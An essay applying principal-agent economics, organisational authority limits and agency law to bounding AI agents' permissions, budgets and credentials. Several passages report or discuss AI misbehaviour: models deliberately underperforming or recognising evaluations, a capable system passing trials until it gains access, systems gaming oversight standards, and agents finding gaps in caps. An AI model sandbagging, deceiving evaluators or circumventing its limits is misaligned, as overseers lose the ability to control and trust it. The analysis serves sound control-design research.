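# Principal-agent theory and organizational authority limits as models for bounding what AI agents may do

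## How organizations limit the people who act for them

Principal-agent theory is the part of economics that deals with delegation, in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on its behalf. Problems arise because the two have somewhat different goals and different information. Organizations address these problems in practice by setting authority limits, which define what an employee may do without asking someone else. Both the theory and the practice developed around people, but they now also matter for AI agents, because whoever deploys one has to decide what it may do without asking. AI agents here are AI systems that take actions through software tools, accounts or payments rather than only producing text.

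A purchasing clerk in a government office may buy supplies up to a fixed sum, but needs a second signature above that limit and cannot approve their own orders. The clerk is also audited and can lose the job over a breach. More than 250 US federal and tribal bodies use a similar system through SmartPay, a charge card program that the General Services Administration (GSA) administers. According to GSA's *Card / Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training*, each card has one limit per transaction and another per month, and a purchase above either is declined automatically at the till. To spend more, a clerk must first get approval from a supervisor, called the "approving official", or from the coordinator who runs the accounts. Since October 2025, the government has generally counted purchases of up to $15,000 as small enough for simplified buying, according to GSA's *Effective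 October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), though a department may set a lower limit for an individual clerk.

### The clerk's office in general terms

The department is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf someone acts, and the clerk is the agent. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the classic statement of the economic theory, defines the relationship as a contract under which the agent performs a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority". Limits are necessary because the agent makes decisions. A clerk who only typed in orders that someone else had chosen would hardly need one. Once the clerk chooses, there is an information asymmetry, meaning that the clerk knows things about their actions or situation that the department does not, such as whether a cheaper quote came in or whether the supplier is the clerk's cousin.

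Delegation therefore has an agency cost, which Jensen and Meckling divide into three parts. The first is what the principal spends on monitoring. The second is what the agent spends on "bonding", which means assuring the principal that the agent will not harm it or will compensate it for any harm. A clerk can do this by accepting personal liability for improper purchases. The third is the residual loss, the money value of the remaining gap between the clerk's decisions and those that would have served the department best. In a footnote, they count budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, so the clerk's spending limit is part of the agency cost even though nobody is watching when the till refuses the card. They also hold that principal and agent can rarely secure ideal decisions at zero cost. A limit can be too tight as well as too loose. For example, a clerk who cannot buy a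 spare part on Friday afternoon may leave a machine idle until Monday.

An authority limit is a bound on what an agent may do without further permission. Dual approval requires a second agent's consent before an action takes effect. Segregation of duties goes further and splits a transaction so that no one agent can perform all four steps of starting, approving, recording and checking it. In the card program, a colleague should, where possible, sign for the goods that the clerk ordered, and the approving official reviews the receipts and the monthly statement. Fama and Jensen (1983) hypothesize that organizations in general, from partnerships to nonprofits, make the same division by separating the ratifying and monitoring of decisions from initiating them and carrying them out.

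People who act for an organization also owe it a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another's benefit. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a systematic statement of US agency law, gives every agent a duty of loyalty and a separate duty to act only within the authority the principal has actually given.

Accountants also sort controls by when they take effect. A preventive control stops an unwanted action before it happens, as the refused card does. A detective control finds the action afterwards, as matching receipts against the statement does. A corrective control undoes the action, repairs the damage or compensates for it. If the clerk has bought something without approval and the shop will not take it back, the government pays the bill and recovers the money from the clerk. A sanction, by contrast, penalizes the agent for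 the breach. In the card program, sanctions range from a reprimand through dismissal to criminal prosecution.

### How an AI agent gets its authority

Giving authority to software resembles giving it to a clerk, because much of the clerk's authority is already granted through software. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's 2025 rulebook on control design, mentions that managers can convey authority to staff by assigning capabilities to their credentials in a computer system. An AI agent also receives its authority through credentials, as well as through the tools, budget and instructions its principal gives it.

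Credentials are the logins, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. OAuth, a common standard for lending access, lets a person give an application access to an account without revealing the password. In the sequence that *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes, the account's owner consents, a server issues a token that records the consent, its scope and its duration, and the application presents that token to the service that holds the data. Such a token resembles a purchase card with blocked shop categories and an expiry date.

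OAuth, however, fits AI agents poorly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it is designed for cases where a human consents at the time and access passes over a single hop, from one application to one service. An AI agent may act long after a human last checked on it and call several services in one task. Developers who apply the standard unchanged either let the agent replay the user's own token or give it a permanent key that grants far too much access. Replaying the user's token is like borrowing a colleague's purchase card, which makes it impossible to tell from the record who bought what. GSA forbids this even for the clerk's supervisor.

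*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes fixing this by having the user register the AI agent with an identity provider and then issue a separate delegation token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) likewise favors tokens that name both the delegating user and the acting agent. Neither approach settles what happens when one AI agent passes work to a second and the second to a third. *AI Identity* reports that, as of April 2026, no production-ready standard let every service along such a chain verify the authorization back to the human who started it.

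Tools are the functions that a developer connects to the model, such as searching records, sending an email or paying an invoice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it is authorized to take. A permission covers one specific operation, a grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation from a user or reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. In the paper's example, an assistant must prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. Reading the records, passing them to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with a reviewer and sending the final version each need a separate decision, and permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it.

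Security engineers would like to apply least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access that its task needs. With an AI agent it is often unclear beforehand what that is. The user states a goal and the agent picks the steps, revising them as results come in, and two routes to the same report may call for quite different access. Zhou and Zhang conclude that a finished task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority while finishing it. (The same holds for a clerk who has been told to furnish a meeting room, though the clerk chooses among fewer routes and more slowly.)

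A budget limits how much money an agent may spend or how many calls it may make to a service. Caps on single payments have long been vulnerable to splitting. In an example from GSA, Joe wants a hundred widgets, finds that they cost more than the threshold, and asks the shop to ring them up as two sales. The regulations forbid this by treating all parts of one need as one purchase. A per-transaction check cannot detect the split, and a monthly ceiling only limits the damage. Designers of AI agents have met the same problem. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that keeps a history of the session, its scope and its budget so that it can refuse forbidden combinations of actions as well as forbidden single actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes making the cap depend on trust. AI agents with a poor reputation would face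 compulsory oversight and limits on transaction value. A sub-agent would get only the part of its parent's access that its task requires, and a suspicious pattern would cancel active tokens all along the chain of delegation.

Instructions are the loosest of these limits. A principal can write "do not spend more than $500" into the text the model receives, even if no payment system enforces it. Much of a human agent's authority is similar, since in law it depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. But an instruction restrains an AI agent only as far as the model follows it, and the model reads it alongside everything else it retrieves while working. A document may properly supply facts for the report but, as Zhou and Zhang describe the problem, it should not gain the power to approve a wider disclosure just because the agent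 has read it.

### Five ways a limit can work

So the same words, "no more than $500", may be a limit that a payment system enforces or a request that the agent could disregard. To judge whether a mechanism will carry over from clerks to AI agents, we need to know how it works. Mechanisms work in five important ways, each based on different assumptions about the agent's motives.

| How the mechanism works | The clerk | An AI agent | What it presupposes about the agent's motives |
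|---|---|---|---|
| It restricts options | The till refuses the card | The token does not cover the action | Nothing |
| It changes what the agent gains or loses | Dismissal, fines, promotion | Rewards or penalties that the agent can anticipate | The agent values something that the principal can give or withhold |
| Others check | Approving official, auditor | Human reviewer, second model | Nothing, if the check catches the action itself |
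| The principal chooses whom to trust | References, a clean record | Tests, a clean log | Good conduct so far reflects motives that will last |
| The agent's loyalty or conscience | Professional ethics | Trained dispositions | The agent is in fact loyal or conscientious |

Most real controls combine several of these. An audit can detect an improper order whatever the clerk's character, and it can also deter the clerk from placing one, but only if the clerk minds being caught. People who call audits effective usually mean both effects, though only detection is certain to still work with a different agent. Similarly, cancelling an AI agent's token restricts its options and so stops further damage whatever the agent "wants". We would need evidence that the prospect of losing access changes what the agent does before calling this a sanction in the sense that dismissal is one.

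Checking an agent's work requires assumptions about the reviewer, though not about the agent. The card program gives approving officials a reason to look closely because their department may hold them financially responsible for payments they failed to examine. Even so, GAO concedes that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent two employees from colluding. A second AI model used as a reviewer lacks that financial incentive because it has no salary to lose. It may also be prone to correlated error, in which two checkers miss the same mistake without either having a bad motive.

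The fourth route, giving an agent more authority because of its past performance, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A track record is good evidence of competence at the tasks it covers, but it is evidence of good motives only if the agent was not behaving well just to gain trust. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but a footnote lists controlled studies in which leading models deliberately underperformed in evaluations or recognized that they were being evaluated. They add that an AI agent with no hidden agenda can still go wrong by pursuing a badly specified objective to the letter. Appealing to loyalty does little to prevent that failure, while refusing a payment works regardless of the agent's motives.

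### Why it matters: capability and power

People disagree about how far such limits can be relied on. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates an AI system's capability from its power, defined as "the ability to modify one's environment". The fear is that growing capability will first give AI systems more power, and that this power will then lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will likely keep rising indefinitely, but deny that power must rise with it. They argue that people who worry about superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and rely on alignment, which means giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep growing capability from turning into greater power.

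Two clerks with the same card can spend the same amount, however skilled each one is, and only the department can raise that limit.

To keep capability and power apart, Narayanan and Kapoor draw largely on practices that organizations and engineers already use. They list auditing, real-time monitoring, least privilege, circuit breakers that halt operations when some threshold is passed, and designs that keep actions reversible, and they count existing financial controls among the layers of protection. They have little faith in human approval of every action, because they think it either becomes rubber-stamping or loses out to less careful competitors. They also expect organizations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with serious ones. Nearly all of these measures work by restricting, checking or selecting agents rather than by relying on their loyalty, so most would not depend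 on AI agents having humanlike motives. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as a statement of a worldview, and it does not test whether the measures work.

Sceptics doubt that these limits will work on AI agents. Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and that act at unprecedented speed and scale. Those who warn about superintelligence argue that a sufficiently capable system with its own aims would pass every trial and wait to act until it had the access it needed. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They reply that AI also helps to detect it and that the defender can examine the inside of the system. No employer can do that with a clerk, which is one reason to think that AI agents might even be easier to limit than employees.

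Joe's widget purchases illustrate the disagreement. Joe could not raise his spending limit, but he was clever enough to see that he could get around it by splitting a large purchase into two small ones. If capability mostly makes an agent better at its job, the limit holds and the principal benefits from a more capable agent. If it also makes the agent better at finding what the limit fails to cover, a more capable agent can gain power despite the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say control is much more tractable if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Those who reject that condition have to ask whether a limit can hold against an agent that is better at finding gaps than its principal is at closing them.

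## What economic models of delegation predict

Economists have modelled delegation since the 1970s, and their models are of two kinds. In payment models, the principal changes what the agent stands to gain or lose, through bonuses, fines or the threat of dismissal. In restriction models, no money changes hands and the principal narrows the agent's choices, as a spending limit on a company card does. Only the payment models require an agent that cares about what it gains or loses.

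### Paying for results

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) sets out the standard payment model. An agent privately chooses an action, usually interpreted as effort, and the principal sees only the result, which also depends on luck. A bad result may come from low effort or bad luck, so the principal cannot simply pay for effort. Instead, the principal chooses a rule that sets the agent's pay for each possible result. The rule must leave the agent at least as well off as turning the job down would, and it must lead the agent to choose the effort the principal is counting on.

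If the principal could see the agent's action, a fixed wage with a penalty for departing from the agreed action would be enough. When the principal can see only the result, pay has to rise or fall with how strongly that result suggests the agent made the expected effort. This makes the agent's pay depend partly on luck, which a risk-averse agent dislikes.

Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks. When his effort is visible, the repairman gets a flat 1/4 and the machine runs for an average of 1 unit of time. When his effort is hidden, the best pay rule is (1/4 + x/2)², where x is the running time. Pay is then only 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, and it rises increasingly steeply with running time. Even with this rule, effort and average running time are half their levels under visible effort, and the weighted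 welfare of the two parties drops from 3/4 to 9/16.

The result depends on the agent disliking both risk and effort. An agent who does not mind risk can bear all of it, in effect by renting the machine from its owner, and the problem disappears. Holmström remarks in a footnote that the problem also disappears if effort is no burden to the agent up to some level and impossible beyond it, because a flat wage then buys everything the agent can do. An AI agent may not fit this second case, even though software does not get tired, because somebody pays for its computing time and may prefer that it use less.

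Holmström also proves that any extra information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. In the model, this gain comes from the principal using the information to adjust the agent's pay. AI agents' actions usually leave logs, but where there is no pay to adjust, a log helps only if the principal can use it to stop an action, repair its effects or choose a different agent next time.

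Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, writing and speech. In the model, the agent divides limited attention among tasks, so a reward for one draws attention away from the rest. A purchasing clerk on a bonus for every order filled, for example, would soon stop looking for cheaper quotes. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. The best contract can be a fixed wage even when a good measure exists and the agent responds strongly to money.

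Holmström and Milgrom suggest two remedies that don't require a bonus. The employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, or it can forbid competing activities. They write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives" and that employers use them most where performance is hard to assess. A salesperson on commission can be allowed more private errands in working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his research as moving from models of pay alone to models in which firms make extensive use of nonfinancial instruments. This work gives a principal who cannot measure what it most cares about a reason to limit an agent's authority, and that reason does not depend on the agent being an AI.

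### Deterring a breach

A sanction is a payment with the sign reversed. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, asked how a government should choose its spending on police and courts, which affects the probability of catching offenders, together with the size and form of the punishment. The reasoning carries over to a firm. Suppose that a breach brings the agent a gain g, that the principal detects it with probability p, and that detection costs the agent a sanction S. An agent who cares only about the average outcome will refrain if

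p × S > g.

If g is 1,000 and the principal detects one breach in ten, S must exceed 10,000. Detecting every second breach brings the figure down to 2,000. With S = 0 the left side is zero, and no detection probability is high enough. (If the principal also takes back the gain whenever it detects a breach, the required sanction at one in ten falls only from 10,000 to 9,000.)

Employers rely mostly on dismissal to discipline workers, but dismissal hurts only if the job is better than the worker's alternatives. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models the labor market on this basis. A worker who could immediately get an equally good job would have no reason to fear dismissal, so employers pay more than the work itself requires, and they hire fewer people at the higher wage. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal a threat.

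In their model, deterring shirking requires pay that exceeds the sum of the worker's outside prospects and the cost of effort by (r + b)e/q, where e is the worker's yearly cost of effort, q is the yearly rate at which the employer catches shirkers, r is the worker's discount rate and b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons. With e = 10,000, r = 5% and b = 15%, this premium is 4,000 a year if q is 0.5 and 20,000 if q is 0.1, so poor monitoring is expensive even when the threat of dismissal works. An AI agent has no wage to lose and no unemployment to fear, and experiments would have to show whether one nonetheless acts as though such threats mattered.

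Becker's inequality suggests that a principal can save money by auditing rarely and punishing severely. This policy fails when the agent cannot pay the penalty. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem: people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause treat any larger penalty as if it equalled those assets, and so take too little care. A fine of 10,000 deters an agent with only 2,000 to lose no more than a fine of 2,000 would, so to deter breaches worth 1,000 to the agent, the principal would have to detect more than half of them. In 1984 Shavell had argued that inability to pay is a reason to regulate risky conduct in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

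An AI agent owns nothing unless someone sets up an account for it, and even then losing the money may not deter it. It is an extreme case of Shavell's injurer who cannot pay for the harm they cause. The vendor and the deploying organization do have assets, so a fine can give them a reason to build tighter limits.

### Restricting the options

Restriction models describe limits of this kind. In his 1977 dissertation, Holmström asked which decisions a principal should permit if it cannot pay the agent for good ones. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved important cases in 1991, and in 2008 Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek found general conditions under which a simple range of permitted decisions is best.

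Suppose a clerk can see how much money an office needs, but the department cannot. The need, n, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, in units of $10,000. The clerk chooses how much to spend, y. The department's loss is (y − n)², so large errors hurt much more than small ones. The clerk's loss is (y − n − b)², so the clerk always wants to spend b more than the office needs. In this example, b is 0.2.

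With full discretion, the clerk always buys 0.2 more than the need, n, and the department loses 0.2² = 0.0400. With no discretion, the department fixes the amount at its best guess, 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The department therefore does better by letting the clerk decide, because the clerk knows the need and the bias is small enough that the loss is lower than from guessing.

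A cap does better than either. Under a cap c, the clerk buys n + b as long as this fits, that is, while n is below c − b. For any greater need the clerk buys c. The loss is b² over the stretch where the cap does not bind and (c − n)² over the rest. Adding up over all possible needs gives

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when 1 − c = b, so the best cap is 1 − b, or 0.8. The expected loss there is b² − (4/3)b³ = 0.0293, about a quarter less than with full discretion. The cap binds when the need is above 0.6, and the average need in those cases is 0.8, so the cap replaces the clerk's choice with the department's best guess of the need.

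A more biased agent should get a lower cap. At b = 0.5 the best cap is 0.5, and the clerk always hits it, so the clerk has no discretion left. Choosing the right cap therefore requires knowing the agent's motives, though enforcing it does not. The next table shows a department's expected loss when it sets the cap at 0.8 but has misjudged the clerk's bias.

| Clerk's actual bias | No cap | Cap of 0.8 | Best cap for that bias |
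|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1193 | 0.0833 |
| 0.8 | 0.6400 | 0.1733 | 0.0833 |

The mistaken cap still limits the loss. A clerk with a bias above 0.8 will spend 0.8 every time, so the department's loss never exceeds 0.1733, though that is about twice what it would lose by deciding everything itself. If the clerk instead wants to spend 0.2 too little, the cap never binds and the department needs a minimum.

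A principal who is unsure of the agent's bias should set a lower cap than one who knows the bias equals its average. Averaging the slope over the possible biases gives a best single cap of 1 minus the root mean square of the bias, as long as every possible bias is below the cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the cap should be about 0.72, compared with 0.8 for a known bias of 0.2. This is a reason to start a new AI agent with a low cap, since nobody has measured its bias, which might not even run in the expected direction.

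All of this assumes that the cap holds. Strong enforcement matters most when the agent's aims are furthest from the principal's. If a clerk with a bias of 0.2 gets round the cap, the loss goes back to 0.0400, still well below the 0.0833 of no delegation. For a clerk with a bias of 0.4, the best cap gives a loss of 0.0747, only slightly better than no delegation, and removing the cap raises the loss to 0.1600. If this clerk gets round the cap more than about one time in ten, the department would do better to decide by itself.

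These models also assume that the principal sets the agent's limits. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that the vendor of a commercial AI system has already set some of them. Training fixes how far the system's recommendations can move from their default, and the deploying organization can steer the system within that range but cannot widen it. Park measures the distance with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A system that favors one option 90% of the time needs a shift of at least 0.51 units to switch its preference, and one that favors it 99.9% of the time needs at least 2.76. Park also compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training and found the later one much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. The study covered advice, not payments or other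 actions, but the point applies to any deployer, which can restrict what a vendor's model will do more easily than it can expand it.

### Supervisors and unwritten terms

So far the principal has done its own checking, but in most organizations someone else does it. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole asked what happens if that person can be bribed. In his model, a supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide this evidence but not forge it, and the agent may pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the principal must make reporting the evidence worth at least as much to the supervisor as hiding it is worth to the agent.

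Collusion complicates Becker's cheap policy further. A clerk facing a sanction of 10,000 would gain by paying the approving official any bribe below that sum, so the official's reward for reporting has to match the sanction. Doubling the sanction also doubles the largest bribe the clerk would pay, if the clerk can afford it.

Tirole's remedy relies on the supervisor's self-interest. If the supervisor is a second AI model, it may have no use for a bribe. That would remove the usual motive for collusion, but it would also make a reward for honest reports ineffective.

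Nearly all real contracts are also incomplete, meaning that they do not specify what the parties should do in every situation. Much of the theory of incomplete contracts therefore concerns who decides in the situations a contract does not cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behavior during training, as an incomplete contract. The system optimizes the score its designers wrote down, which differs from what they and other affected people actually value.

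Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people use law, custom and common decency to fill in the missing terms. A clerk told only to "buy the cheapest toner" will not buy stolen toner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems lack this connection to outside norms and institutions, and they propose research on building systems that can replicate the human thinking that fills these gaps. Until that research succeeds, a deployer can require the AI agent to ask someone else to decide whenever its instructions do not cover an action. This rule helps only when the agent, or the software around it, recognizes the gap.

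### Contracts with AI agents

Since 2026, several researchers have applied these models directly to AI agents. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) addresses a flaw in charging for AI work by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes. An operator paid per token earns more by padding the work, and can also profit by secretly running a cheaper model than the customer expects. The paper instead proposes giving the agent a share α of the value of the result. The agent then chooses a model and a token budget, both hidden from the principal.

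Spending more tokens improves the result with diminishing returns, up to a maximum quality M. The agent spends no tokens until its share α of the value exceeds a threshold τ, which is higher for costly models and lower for effective ones. Above the threshold, quality is M(1 − τ/α). If only one model is available, the principal does best to offer a share equal to the square root of τ. For τ = 0.04, a 20% share yields 80% of the maximum quality and leaves the principal with 64% of the maximum value. If the agent can choose between a cheap model and a more capable one, there may be a second, higher threshold at which it switches to the capable model, and the principal may gain by raising the share to that level.

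Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to pairs of real language models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and found that a simulated principal and agent learned to behave much as the theory predicts. The simulated agent, however, was a bandit algorithm, a simple program that tries options and keeps those with the higher payoff, so it responds to incentives by design. The result is credible for a company that runs an AI service and pays the computing bill, but it leaves open whether the language model itself would respond to being offered a share.

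*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts Becker's model instead. One AI model, the solver, answers questions and has some incentive to bluff. Another, the auditor, can inspect the answers, but inspection uses resources. The solver's condition for behaving well has the same form as p × S > g, with the incentive to bluff replacing g and the gap between reward and punishment replacing S. The auditor also has to weigh whether to inspect, since checking honest work wastes resources.

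This second calculation changes the prediction. When both sides have adjusted, the auditor inspects with probability g/S, just enough to leave the solver indifferent between answering honestly and dishonestly. With a temptation of 1,000 and a sanction of 10,000, the auditor inspects 10% of the time, and doubling the sanction lowers this to 5%. The share of honest answers stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's payoffs, which are the reward for a catch, the cost of an inspection and the penalty for a false alarm. If these are 10, 1 and 2, the solver is honest (10 − 1)/(10 + 2) = 75% of the time. A principal who wants more honesty has to change these payoffs, for example by raising the reward for a catch or lowering the cost of an inspection.

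Because this balance is unstable, Agarwal and colleagues used a controller to keep adjusting the rewards while both models trained. They tried it on a small open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, whose solver could write a program or decline and whose auditor could write a test meant to break the program. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses, counting refusals, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On 400 new problems, the rate was 57% with the controller and 84% with a simple right-or-wrong reward, but the model trained with the controller also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had a single training run.

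Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" narrowly, to mean a training signal that makes a behavior more probable, without supposing that the model thinks about rewards. Deterrence in this sense happens during training, while the model's weights (its internal numbers) are still changing. A company that deploys the finished model cannot make it more careful by announcing a heavier fine, unless training happens to have made it sensitive to such announcements.

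*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a test for any supposed incentive. If two arrangements leave an agent with the same options, payoffs and beliefs, it will choose the same action under both. A promised bonus that the agent can never spend changes at most its beliefs. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, Su found that wording about rewards had no detectable effect on success, while giving the agent more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the cost.

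A stronger model with more computing time succeeds more often whether or not the allowance motivates it, so the gain from extra resources is not evidence of motivation. Su also simulates a full employment relationship, with verified bonuses, tenure and promotion to wider authority, and verified success rises from 54% to 81%. But the simulated agent chooses its effort by maximizing a formula that includes bonus and tenure. The simulation therefore shows how an agent that responds to these incentives would behave, but it cannot show that a real agent responds to them.

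### Does the literature bear on AI risk?

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the theory should be applied widely because AI agents know things their principals do not and can acquire goals of their own, the two ingredients of every agency problem. It also argues that economics already has definitions for forms of scheming such as "deferred subversion". There is sharper disagreement about what the theory predicts for agents much more capable than their principals.

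The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control. In his account, powerful systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits or fewer complaints, and these goals drift away from what people want. Systems that seek influence also game whatever standard people apply to them, until humans can no longer correct the course.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that nothing in the large literature on agency suggests that more intelligent agents make delegation harder. Economists have found many things that do, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and agents who can easily coordinate. Hanson notes that the models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the typical losses are still modest. He expects the losses from delegation to grow roughly in step with its benefits. An agent who does twice as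 much good may also waste or pocket twice as much, and the principal still comes out ahead. He asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch looking for advisers, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

Armstrong (2019) argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that economists see modest losses from delegation because they study settings in which institutions punish gross betrayal. He cites real child monarchs as counterexamples. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost the throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. One reader objected that such cases prove little unless advisers depose children more often than adults, and Armstrong gives no figures for that. The cases do show that the size of the loss depends on who can enforce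 the bargain, whereas most payment models assume that a working court will enforce it.

Hanson's point about rational agents is weaker than it looks. The clerk in the cap example above is perfectly rational but can only name an amount. A more intelligent clerk would behave no differently, because the model leaves no room for tricks like Joe's splitting of the purchase. In nearly all principal-agent models, the principal knows every action open to the agent, and the agent rarely reasons better than the principal. A few models include actions the principal has not thought of, but the damage in those models follows almost directly from which actions the modeler included.

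Christiano's story also doesn't depend on enormous losses on each task. An employee can earn an ordinary salary, save it for years and then use it to take over the firm. Agency theory provides a way to measure the salary but little insight into the takeover.

Hanson regards objections like these as generic, because anyone can complain that a theory doesn't cover every combination of assumptions, and he puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case. But the untested assumptions here are the ones in dispute, namely whether the principal can foresee what the agent might do and whether anyone can hold the agent to its terms. The literature therefore supports neither side's forecast. Restriction models come closest to the practical question, but they compute the best cap for an agent that cannot exceed it. A department has to find out by other means whether a given AI agent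 can exceed its cap.

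## What agency and fiduciary law adds

Agency law determines who pays when an agent exceeds its cap, whereas restriction models describe an agent that stays under it. Its rules come mainly from centuries of court decisions, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement* organizes. The rules assume an agent who can owe a duty and pay for breaching it.

### Actual and apparent authority

An agent's actual authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent can reasonably infer from them. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The agent finds a carrier that charges $95 and one that charges $75 but has had problems lately. Since the principal named no carrier, the agent may choose the more expensive one without asking.

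The broader the task, the more an agent must infer. Kolt discusses an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open what to sell, to whom and how. Under the Restatement, a human agent must work out what the principal would reasonably want, and must sometimes ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often, but every question takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

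Apparent authority depends on what an outsider has reason to believe. If something a department says or does leads a supplier to reasonably believe that a clerk may place an order, the order binds the department even if the clerk had no permission. For example, if a department gives a clerk the title "head of purchasing" but privately tells the clerk to spend no more than $500, it will usually have to honor an ordinary $2,000 order from a supplier who didn't know about the limit. The private instruction gives the department a claim against the clerk but little protection against the supplier, while a payment system that refuses the $2,000 protects the department against both.

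The rules on who pays follow from this distinction.

| Situation | Human agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its limit, but the outsider reasonably relies on appearances the principal created | The principal must honor the deal and can reclaim its loss from the agent | The principal must honor the deal and has no agent to reclaim from |
| The outsider has no good reason to believe the agent has authority | The principal owes nothing, and the agent must usually compensate the outsider | Unsettled, since a court may treat the order as the principal's own |
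| The principal learns the facts and accepts the deal anyway | The principal must honor the deal | The principal must honor the deal |

Riedl and Desai explain that if the agent in the delivery example spends $150, the agent owes the principal the extra $50. An AI agent can't owe that money, and the Restatement doesn't count software as an agent, because only people, organizations and other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations qualify. A comment in the 2006 text describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The term "AI agent" thus describes what a system does, while its legal position is closer to that of a faulty tool than a disobedient employee.

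A tool can still commit its owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed its actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to complete deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange then reversed them. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had no right to do so. To decide whether the side that profited had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority asked what its programmer had known or believed. The majority could answer this because the programs followed fixed rules. When a language model picks its own steps, nobody may have had anything like the disputed deal in mind.

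### Loyalty, care and subagents

The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take a secret profit, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has breached the duty even though the principal got the widgets at the price it expected.

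The duty of care requires an agent to show the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar work. An agent who claims special skill must perform like people who have it. A clerk who misreads a quote and overpays may have breached this duty, whereas one who overpays a cousin has breached the duty of loyalty.

AI agents can breach the standard of loyalty without wanting anything for themselves. Suppose a user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. Riedl and Desai point out that the agent might buy at $450 because the company that runs it has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. The conflict of interest is the company's, and the company has assets and can be sued, so a legal duty of loyalty could work quite well if legislators or courts imposed it on the company. Kolt lists possible rules, including a duty to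 disclose conflicts, a duty of confidentiality and a presumption of disloyalty that the agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions served the user.

The duty of disclosure is also hard to apply to AI agents. A human agent must tell the principal facts that the agent knows, or should know, the principal would want. Kolt notes that how to find out what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, is still an open scientific question.

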